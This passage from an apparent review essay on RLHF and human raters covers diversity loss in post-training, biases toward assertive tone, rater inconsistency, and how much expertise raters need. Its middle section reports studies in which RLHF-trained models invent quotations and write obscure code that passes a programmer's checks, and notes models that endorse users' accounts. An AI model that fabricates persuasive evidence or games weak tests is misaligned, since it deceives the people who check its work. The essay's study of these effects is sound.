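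These comparisons cover all of post-training, and ratings may not be the main cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* also measured how much answers differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, a version of Olmo 3 that learned to reason from two other models' examples lost 62% of the base model's variety during training on demonstrations and only another 4% during training on comparisons. On PRISM's questions about values, it lost 78% in total.

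In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism versus collectivism, to isolate the effect of one-sided training. Whether they used demonstrations, DPO or RLHF, the favoured side came to dominate the model's ordinary answers. This happened even on questions about work and family, which they had left out of the training, so a preference can spread to subjects that no training example covered.

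The models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when told to. If the same happened with a scientific controversy, a model might not give the minority position even when asked. But the researchers trained the models much harder in one direction than a developer normally would, and some models could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing its multiple-choice answers.

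As a remedy, Dierking and colleagues propose that developers set a target for how often each view should appear. With a penalty for missing the target, the optimum is

new share of a view ∝ (its share after ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (its target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and a stronger penalty raises it. Suppose that ordinary RLHF leaves a minority view with 2% of answers and the target is 30%. At α = 0.5 the view gets 9%, and at α = 0.9 it gets 24%. Within each view, the better-rated answers keep their advantage. In small first tests, a version of this method moved models closer to the target. For a specialist dispute, someone would still have to know that the minority view exists and decide how often it deserves a mention.

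### What unrated fields gain

Post-training also improves answers in fields with few ratings. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training prompts were in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could sometimes follow instructions in other languages, though it sometimes replied in English. It could also answer questions about code, another rare subject in the data. Similarly, a lichenologist who asks for a comparison in a table benefits from ratings on unrelated subjects.

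Current models also do well on some expert tests. *NitiBench+* (2026) covers 17 fields of Thai law and gives models a search tool. Averaged over 33 models, scores ranged only from 4.11 in the hardest field to 4.86 in the easiest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 7.16 and 8.17, so the choice of model mattered far more than the field. Raters are unlikely to have covered all 17 fields equally well, so the small differences between fields suggest that general ability and access to the law can make up for much of the missing feedback.

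Larger gaps can appear within a field. On the German tax exams in *SteuerLLM* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 earned 62% of the points for fundamentals and 35% for the taxation of partnerships. That 35% was the highest score of any model tested on partnerships, but it is uncertain because the exams had only four questions on the subject.

### Scarce on the web or suppressed by training?

A model may leave out a specialist point because the web text it learned from contained too little about it, or because later training made the model less likely to mention it. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) describes these two cases as "either not encoding or not generating" rarer perspectives. More ratings can do little in the first case, because ideal training only multiplies the probabilities the model already assigns to answers.

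We can't tell the two apart from test scores alone. DeepSeek-R1 may do badly on partnerships because little was written about them, because it was trained to simplify, or because the questions are hard. The text it learned from may also be outdated. In 69 of the 74 narcotics cases in *NitiBench+*, the court had applied law that has since been repealed, so a model could have learned a lot about such cases and still give the wrong answer.

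Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared models' output with text the models were probably trained on. They collected Goodreads reviews of 742 books and had models write reviews of the same books. The average sentiment of the human reviews varied widely from book to book, while nearly all the averages for Llama 2's chat version were strongly positive. Negative reviews were evidently not scarce, so something in the model's training or use had suppressed them. The researchers think post-training is probably the cause, though they had to guess which text the models were trained on.

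Comparing a base model with its chat version, as Peter and colleagues did, shows what post-training changed but not what pretraining had already left out. Dierking and colleagues went further by controlling the training. When a model no longer gave the other side's answer, it usually couldn't recognise that answer either. But a little training in recognising both sides' answers raised its success at following either side from near zero to over 90% on new questions. The knowledge had mostly survived, although the two tasks' similar wording may have helped.

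Olmo 3 would allow a fuller test on a real specialist topic because its developers have released its training data and the versions from each stage. Researchers could count the documents that discuss yeasts in lichens, then ask the base model and each later version the same question many times. If the documents exist and the base model sometimes mentions the yeasts, researchers could find the stage at which the mentions disappear and tell whether demonstrations, comparisons or automatic checks suppressed them.

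## What can raters judge, and what do they miss?

Anyone can see whether an answer about lichens comes in the table the user asked for, but few people would notice that it leaves out the yeasts. Raters usually have minutes for each task, so they judge some qualities of an answer much better than others. The table lists the main ones, roughly from easiest to hardest:

| Quality | What a rater has to do to judge it |
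|---|---|
| Tone and clarity | Read the answer |
| Following instructions | Compare the answer with the request |
| Factual accuracy | Know the facts or look them up |
| Sound reasoning | Check that each step follows from the last |
| Working code | Run it on inputs that would expose a fault |
| Completeness | Know what a full answer would contain |

The order of the last four is partly guesswork and varies with the topic, but the evidence is stronger for separating them from the first two.

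### Which errors count in an overall score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what a single overall score captures. They listed ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, ignoring a required format, going off topic, stating something false and misreporting a text supplied with the prompt. One group of raters marked 900 answers for these errors, and another group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four models.

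Raters agreed most about refusals, scoring 0.94 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect. They agreed least about factual errors, at 0.64. The researchers say this is because anyone can spot a refusal, while checking a fact takes work. Some of the difference may also come from how rarely raters answer "yes", since they will almost always agree when nearly all their answers are "no".

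Refusals also lowered the overall scores most, while factual errors and misreported texts lowered them much less. The raters who gave the scores may have cared less about these errors or missed them. Part of the difference could also be statistical, because errors that people mark unreliably tend to look like weak predictors. Whatever the cause, a model trained on such scores would be penalized more for refusing to answer than for getting a fact wrong.

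To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it lower than the answer beside it more than 97% of the time, so they reliably notice when an answer has nothing to do with the request. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers, even though a summary of the wrong news story can be true and consistent. The researchers suspect that raters' first impressions affect the rest of their judgments. Splitting a rating into separate dimensions, as Coyne recommends, may therefore not fully separate accuracy from style.

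None of the ten kinds of error covers omissions, so raters in this study had no place to record them. Omissions are also harder to catch than false statements, which someone can look up. If only one of two answers mentions a dangerous drug interaction, the difference may prompt the rater to ask whether it matters, but if both leave it out, nothing in front of the rater suggests that anything is missing.

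### How an assertive tone hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about tone. One was to answer cautiously, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another was to answer with authority. Two more were to use very simple or very complex language. Raters then judged how assertive and complex the answers sounded. Their ratings followed the models' instructions, which suggests that people judge tone well, though the raters partly confused assertiveness and complexity.

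Raters judged facts less well. The researchers checked 300 answers for each kind of error and compared their results with the raters' marks. Raters missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

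The researchers are not specialists in every topic they checked, and they knew what they were testing. They call their marks a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate. Still, their results are more direct evidence of a bias against doubt than the reward model's scores for answers about capital cities, because people judged whole answers.

The overall scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, which is hard to interpret because good answers may simply sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF on a lot of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers had the same overall score. They offer this as preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models assertive, but they compared only a few models, which differ in many ways. The one they found most "humble" was made by Cohere, where two of the three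 researchers worked.

A model can also acquire the manner of a well-informed assistant without the knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama models on answers from ChatGPT, mostly ones that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the new models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They rated roughly 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On a test of factual questions, however, the 13-billion-parameter Llama model got worse:

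| Model | Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| Llama 13B | 20 |
| Llama 13B trained on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers | 15 |
| Llama 13B trained on short factual answers from ChatGPT | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

The broad training did teach style. When ChatGPT wrote a list, the base model also wrote one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation both give an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's version is mostly correct, but everything in the imitation's list is wrong.

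Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers without expertise or plenty of time can miss such errors. That's plausible, but the factual test used different questions from the 255 prompts the raters saw. A model that is bad at trivia may still write a decent birthday message, and the raters may have been right about many of the answers they judged. The researchers had removed prompts about coding because they didn't think crowd workers could review the answers reliably. The study is most convincing as further evidence, this time from human judges, that a high win rate doesn't show how much a model knows.

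### Three minutes to check an argument, ten to check a program

These studies compared finished models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether RLHF itself makes errors harder for people to catch. They called this effect "U-Sophistry", short for "unintended sophistry".

The researchers used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to answer a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained it with two reward models, one that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments and one that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a model of similar size wrote Python programs. Instead of a reward model, the researchers used an automatic check that rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests supplied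 with the problem. This imitated the programmers in a pilot study, who mostly tried a couple of simple inputs.

Thirty-five readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the arguments, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own inputs. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers had already dropped people who did badly or were careless in a trial round. Each group judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

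RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three set-ups, but people approved more answers:

| Measure | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

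The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. It contains the paper's best-known results: false approvals rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. In the first reading set-up, people's judgments after RLHF were less accurate than random guessing.

Lack of effort doesn't explain this. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and tried slightly more inputs. The effect wasn't due to a few gullible people either, since 71% to 90% of participants made more mistakes after RLHF, depending on the set-up.

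The written comments help explain what went wrong. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and an argument might start in favor of one option and end in favor of the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and the made-up evidence fitted the claim. In a question about academic publishing, the RLHF version supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic figures, and the reader wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

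The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Programmers then relied on running tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the programmer tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and it had a clear structure and an error that was easy to find.

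Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for right answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make errors more convincing, and the problem came from using a reward that didn't reliably track correctness.

### Errors in the experiment

How much this says about ordinary RLHF depends on whether the researchers' rewards were realistic. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found several problems:

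- In the reading task, the reward model saw the question, the options and the argument but not the passage, so it had no way of telling whether the argument was true.
- During training, the code also cut the passage that the chat model received to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's judgement, this removed the information needed to answer in 86–88% of cases.
- In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder to read.

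A model that can't find the right answer and isn't rewarded for finding it can raise its score only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their models learned to pick the same option, whether A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then corrected one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment.

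The researchers also tested the new model and prompts with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the full passage accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Since that decline disappeared even with the text still missing, the newer model or the new prompts must have helped remove it. This second run therefore doesn't support Chandna and colleagues' claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original decline.

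They say they have "only partial empirical evidence". They did not rerun the programming task or the other reading set-up, which produced the 24-point rise. They also did not ask people to judge the corrected model's answers, so they have shown that it was right more often but not that its remaining errors were easy to spot. They accept that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback.

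According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limits were part of the design, since real raters also work with too little time and information. The first author added that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other information, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. The reply gives a reason to withhold the passage from the reward model, but it's a much weaker defence of withholding most of it from the model that has to answer, because a developer who wants correct answers would normally supply the text.

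The critique therefore removes most of the support for the claim that standard RLHF made the reading model misleading. The programming result is harder to judge. The cuts affected a minority of its problems, but the reward was a crude automatic check, so the result is better evidence about weak tests than about raters.

The bugs were in the training, so they don't affect the measurements of people. Before any RLHF, readers who had the passage at hand misjudged more than four in ten answers, and programmers who could run the code misjudged nearly a third. After RLHF, the same people approved many more wrong answers. So careful, paid raters can miss persuasive errors when neither the reward nor the few minutes they have are enough to check the claim. This may often happen when a lay rater is given a specialist question.

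### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Raters may also have no opinion about the answer they are rating. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, often to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people give some ratings in the same way. One sign is that a person rates the same thing differently on different occasions.

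The researchers looked for such cases in PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values, and found 683 pairs of nearly identical prompts and answers that the same person had scored. In 136 pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of these, the prompt and answer were exactly the same. One rater saw the greeting "Hello" with a standard friendly reply three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100.

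Ghafouri and colleagues classed 57% of the 44 cases as non-opinions like this one. In another 32%, they think the rater formed a judgement on the spot and weighed different things each time. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Such a reply can seem balanced or evasive. The classification depends on the researchers' reading of each case. The percentages also don't show how common non-opinions are among ratings in general, because the 44 cases were selected for having scores that differed.

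The second test concerned wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are, the researchers identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 71% of cases, a rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other. In 17%, they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Because there were only three pairs, a few awkward phrases could have greatly affected these figures.

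Ghafouri and colleagues then found that the more consistent half of raters rated prompts as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

The 18.6% comes from ratings of prompts, so it can't be applied to ordinary preference data, which compares answers. Removing raters at random would also have changed some close verdicts. And a rater who gives nearly everything 95 will look consistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from how people use the scale. The researchers leave open whether a reward model trained without the inconsistent raters would be better. But their result shows that a choice about data cleaning can also be a choice about policy, since dropping the inconsistent raters from this dataset gives a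 developer a stricter definition of harm, even if nobody intended that.

The raters' background and personality predicted little of their inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen it out when hiring. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency also persisted among raters who passed attention checks. They accept that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better.

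### Noise and shared bias

These faults matter for training mainly when raters share them. We can think of a rater's verdict as the sum of the real difference in quality between two answers, a bias that raters share, and an error peculiar to that rater on that occasion. If the individual errors are independent, their average across n raters shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the shared bias stays the same size however many people rate.

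Suppose several raters vote on which of two answers is right. In one case, each rater has a 60% chance of choosing correctly. In the other, the wrong answer sounds more assertive, and the chance is 45%.

| Number of raters | Majority is right (60% each) | Majority is right (45% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 5 | 68% | 41% |
| 25 | 85% | 31% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

In the first case, more raters make up for their individual unreliability. In the second, they make the wrong verdict more certain.

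Most comparisons have only one rater, but training a reward model on thousands of prompts still filters out many individual mistakes. A rater's mistake on a question about mortgages is unlikely to resemble another rater's mistake on a question about Chopin, so the reward model has trouble learning anything from either. An assertive tone, however, can appear in answers on both subjects. If raters slightly favour it each time, the reward model learns to favour it too, and RLHF then exaggerates that preference as it does other mild ones.

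Consistency checks find noise but not shared bias. A rater who is always taken in by a confident tone gives the same verdict every time and agrees with others who are taken in. Screening tests like InstructGPT's have the same limit, because they don't remove bias that the researchers share. Repeated ratings also can't reveal that raters understand an instruction differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may consistently take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

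A shared bias can be overcome if enough raters find the error. Take a correct but hesitant answer and a wrong but assertive one. Let d be the share of raters who find the error and so choose the correct answer, and let a be the share of the others who choose the assertive one. The correct answer then wins this share of comparisons:

1 − a(1 − d)

With a at 70%, and a model that starts out giving each answer half the time, ideal training at β = 0.1 has these results:

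| Raters who find the error, d | Comparisons won by the correct answer | Its share of the model's answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 44% | 8% |
| 30% | 51% | 60% |
| 40% | 58% | 96% |

In this invented example, the model learns to give the wrong answer nearly always if two raters in ten find the error, but learns to give the right one if four in ten do. Hiring more people with the same knowledge and the same few minutes doesn't raise the share who find it. To raise that share, a developer has to give raters more time, better sources or help with checking, or find people who know the subject.

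## How much expertise do raters need?

Not every rater has to find an error. There only need to be enough who do to outweigh those whom the wrong answer persuades. By the earlier formula, a right answer beats a wrong but polished one in 1 − a(1 − d) of comparisons, where d is the share of raters who find the error and a is the share of the others who pick the polished answer. This is more than half if

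d > 1 − 1/(2a)

Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a more polished one that contains an error, and those who find the error always prefer the correct answer. If 60% of the raters who miss the error prefer the polished answer, more than one rater in six has to find the error for most raters to prefer the correct answer. If 80% do, more than three in eight have to find it.

A bare majority of comparisons favouring the right answer doesn't make the model reliable. When the comparisons split evenly, the reward model scores the two answers equally and training favours neither. The last column of the table shows how many raters must find the error for the model to give the right answer 95% of the time. This assumes ideal training at β = 0.1 and a model that initially gives each answer half the time.

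| Raters persuaded by the polish, if they miss the error | Must find the error for an even split | Must find it for 95% right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 29% |
| 70% | 29% | 39% |
| 80% | 38% | 47% |
| 90% | 44% | 53% |

A developer could use such figures to decide how many experts to hire. Suppose lay raters find a certain kind of error 10% of the time and experts find it 80% of the time. If 60% of the raters who miss the error choose the wrong answer because it is more polished, experts have to make about one in ten comparisons for the right answer to win a majority. If 80% do, experts have to make about four in ten. If lay raters find the error 20% of the time instead, the developer needs no experts in the 60% case and needs them for about three in ten comparisons in the 80% case.

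### What the calculation leaves out

Some raters may find the error but forgive it because the rest of the answer is better written. If one in ten raters who find the error forgives it, the thresholds rise from 17% to 20% and from 38% to 43%. Raters may also see errors that aren't there. For example, an expert with outdated knowledge could confidently reject the right answer.

An average detection rate can also hide failures. Suppose 80% of raters who miss an error prefer the wrong answer because it is more polished. Suppose also that 80% of raters find the error on half of the questions, and none do on the other half. The average detection rate is 40%, which is above the threshold, but the right answer wins only 20% of comparisons on the second half, which could well be the specialist questions.

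The calculation also treats the comparisons as votes on a single question, but in practice the reward model combines raters' judgments by learning from many similar pairs. If the model can't detect what made the right answers right, it may learn to reward polish even though most raters weren't misled by it.

Random mistakes do less harm. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed a share of the verdicts in four preference datasets and found that reward models still performed well until that share reached 30–40%. As with raters who choose at random, the reversals mostly made the models' predictions less certain, moving them closer to 50%.

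With 30% of verdicts reversed, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their normal accuracy. These percentages make the models look more robust than they were, because a model that is normally right 70% of the time would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing. The result also doesn't cover errors that raters share, which don't cancel out.

The share of raters who find an error depends on the subject. Few studies measure it directly, but several have compared lay and expert judgments of the same material.

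### Translation

Translation is a good test because many people can read both languages without being trained translators. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared crowd workers' ratings of machine translations with those of professionals, who marked and classified individual errors. The two sets of ratings correlated poorly and ranked the translation systems quite differently. Many automatic measures agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd did. The professionals' error marks also showed a large quality gap between human and machine translations that the crowd's ratings did not show.

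But professional translators also missed this gap when they used simpler rating methods. Their expertise therefore helped most when the task made them look for specific errors. A company that hires specialists and asks them only which answer is better may waste much of what they know.

Lay raters also tend to be more lenient. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined a claim, based on bilingual crowd workers' ratings, that machine translation had matched human quality. It cites an earlier comparison covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little. The crowd workers may have missed errors, but people who only need to understand a text may also reasonably accept clumsier wording.

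### Emotional support

One might expect training to matter less for judging empathy, since everyone has some experience of comforting people. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and a varying number of crowd workers rate 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another responds. The raters answered 21 questions, such as whether the reply encouraged the person to say more.

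The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who agree 80% of the time when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.6. The study used a weighted version, in which large disagreements count more. The median was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the second figure, but its table of individual results supports 0.33.)

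Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the reply began "Yea, we all wish things were different". Experts thought this dismissed the person's feelings by treating the problem as something everyone has. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the others variously thought it validated the feelings, showed understanding or encouraged the person to say more. Neither an hour's training nor averaging several crowd ratings brought crowd workers up to the experts' level of agreement. However, the two groups may have put in different amounts of effort, so expertise may not explain the whole gap.

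In one of the datasets, the people who sought support also rated the replies. On six of its nine questions, the crowd agreed more closely with these support seekers (median kappa 0.33) than the experts did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the seekers simply both gave generous ratings. They may be right, but several of these questions asked whether the reply would make the seeker feel understood or cared for, and the seeker is the best authority on that. Experts can be worse at predicting how a reply feels to the seeker even if they are better at judging whether it follows good practice.

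A second study, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), examined endorsement, which means accepting a writer's account of what caused a problem or who was to blame. Endorsement feels good and may do harm. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It wrote one reply with no special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a therapist. The friend's replies endorsed the writer's account more than the therapist's did.

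Two people with clinical training checked 60 replies for endorsement, as did about three lay raters per reply. The lay majority found endorsement in 18 (60%) of the 30 instances that both experts marked. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Lay raters seldom saw endorsement where both experts saw none. They rated the friend and the therapist almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

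The 60% probably overstates what lay raters would notice in ordinary work. In the study, they had definitions of the behaviour and instructions to look for it, whereas in a preference comparison raters just choose the better reply. The experts agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa 0.40), so the cases they both marked were probably the clearer ones. Raters who notice endorsement also won't necessarily reject it. Chi and colleagues note that it can be appropriate, for instance when someone really has been treated unfairly, and they didn't measure whether it harmed anyone.

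### Medicine and science

The medical comparison uses answers much like those of a deployed chat model. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions from public datasets, where the recorded preferences mostly reflected those of general users. Three physicians judged each pair, and a physician's choice matched the dataset's preference in 60–64% of cases.

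Physicians also often disagree with each other. All three agreed on 55.2% of pairs, and the rest split two to one. In a two-to-one split, only one of the three possible pairings of physicians agrees, so two physicians agree on average in about 70% of cases (0.552 + 0.448/3). Users therefore disagree with physicians only 6 to 10 percentage points more often than physicians disagree with each other. Replacing the users' verdicts with a single physician's would change many labels, but in a good share of these cases another physician would have sided with the user.

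Time may matter as much as training. In *ProMedical* (2026), each expert comparison took about half an hour, including a check against detailed criteria, and a senior physician settled disagreements. Lyu and colleagues report that physicians spent 632 hours in total on 7,034 pairs, or a little over five minutes per pair, divided among everyone who reviewed it. That is enough time for someone with medical training to form a first impression, but not to look up many claims. At *ProMedical*'s pace, three verdicts on each pair would take more than 10,500 hours.

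On the GPQA benchmark, time and web access did not make up for a lack of expertise. Rein, Hou and colleagues published the benchmark in 2023, with 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use the web freely. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

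If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, these scores would mean that the outsiders worked out about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. The outsiders' figure is below both the one-in-six and three-in-eight thresholds, and the experts' is above both. But GPQA uses questions chosen to be hard for outsiders, and finding an answer isn't the same task as noticing an error in one. GPQA is good evidence that intelligent people can't answer some questions even with a search engine and half an hour, but weak evidence of how common such questions are among the prompts raters see. The experts also got a third of the questions wrong.

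Experts may also look for different things in a long answer. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields to compare long answers and explain their choices, and highlighted comprehensiveness, which lay raters find hard to judge.

### Do expert ratings make better models?

Better verdicts don't always produce a better chat model. The reward model may fail to learn what distinguished the experts' choices, or the chat model may already do well on everything the experts noticed. Researchers could test this by having lay raters and experts judge the same pairs, training a separate model on each set of verdicts and comparing the two models, but few such comparisons have been published.

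*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, offers indirect evidence on how much expertise raters need. More than 6,400 raters compared answers to 40,476 prompts. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge prompts that weren't in English. The requirements for general prompts were lower. The researchers trained separate reward models on the different parts of the data and gave them two tests made up of pairs of answers in which the better one was known. In the hard pairs of one test, RM-Bench, the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

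| Comparisons used | Number of comparisons | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| Other languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| General, science and code together | 32,413 | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |

The science raters' comparisons did about as well as the general raters', even though there were only about a quarter as many pairs. Each expert verdict might be worth more, but it might also be that 5,000 pairs are enough, or that science prompts are more useful for these tests. The dataset can't show which explanation is right because nobody without a degree rated the science prompts.

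The reward model with the best result on RM-Bench was trained on comparisons from raters whom the vendor had selected for language rather than subject knowledge. Length and formatting influenced it much less. The model trained on the software engineers' comparisons had the worst result on the hard pairs, barely better than guessing. It also did worse on JudgeBench's coding questions than the model trained on general comparisons (54.8% against 59.5%), although these scores are consistent with a test of only 42 questions, where the difference would be two answers.

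Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the coding result. The engineers' guidelines covered comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the tests measure only correctness. Working programmers might well prefer the same answers the engineers did. Still, hiring professionals didn't remove the bias towards longer answers, and the instructions may have mattered more than the raters' experience.

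The researchers also used the combined English reward model to train a chat model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. It reached 80.7 when trained with an older reward model, which was built on a smaller dataset without the specialist groups. On WildBench, it scored 60.0 with the newer reward model and 58.9 with the older one. The two datasets differ in their prompts, size, raters and the models that wrote the answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from expertise.

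Lyu and colleagues come closer to a controlled test. They had GPT-5.1 draft a rubric for each medical question and physicians revise it. They then trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on the same questions, some with the drafts and others with the revised rubrics. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of health conversations, and LLMEval-Med is another medical test.

| Test | Before training | Drafted rubrics | Physician-revised rubrics |
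|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, hard questions | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| HealthBench, all questions | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| LLMEval-Med, reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
| LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Arena Hard, creative writing | 13.2 | 50.5 | 55.3 |

The physicians' revisions improved four of these five scores, by between 1.7 and 6.9 points. On the hard health questions, the drafts had already brought most of the gain. The revisions lowered the score on safety and ethics, although the researchers write that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent. GPT-5.1 wrote the drafts after seeing which answer the physicians preferred, so the experiment measures what a second round of physicians' work adds. A version based on the users' choices would have made a better comparison.

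The large improvement in creative writing is a reason for caution about all these gains. The model is very unlikely to have learned to write fiction from medical rubrics, so it probably learned something more general from them, such as following instructions closely. Part of the medical improvement may have the same cause.

The sources of these results also have a stake in them. NVIDIA wants developers to use its data, and *ClinAlign*'s lead author works at Ant Group, a technology company. Companies that supply specialists profit when developers believe specialists are necessary. Wang and colleagues argue that expert ratings must be valuable because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialists despite having the strongest models. Their hiring is some evidence of what these companies expect, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the ratings worked, or whether the specialists spent their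 time comparing answers or writing tests.

Researchers could run a cleaner test with MultiPref, a public dataset in which workers with different levels of expertise rated the same pairs of answers, with four ratings per pair. They could train two reward models on identical pairs, changing only whose ratings each model learns from. *ResponseRank* (2025) used the dataset to study how strongly raters preferred an answer, rather than how their expertise affected the results.

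### Experts disagree

A developer who hires experts still has to decide how to handle their disagreements. For professional translators, *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians marked whether a clinical decision promoted a value, violated it or had no bearing on it, and two physicians agreed 59% of the time. They usually disagreed about whether the value was at stake, and rarely about whether the decision promoted or violated it. Defining the task more clearly might reduce that disagreement.

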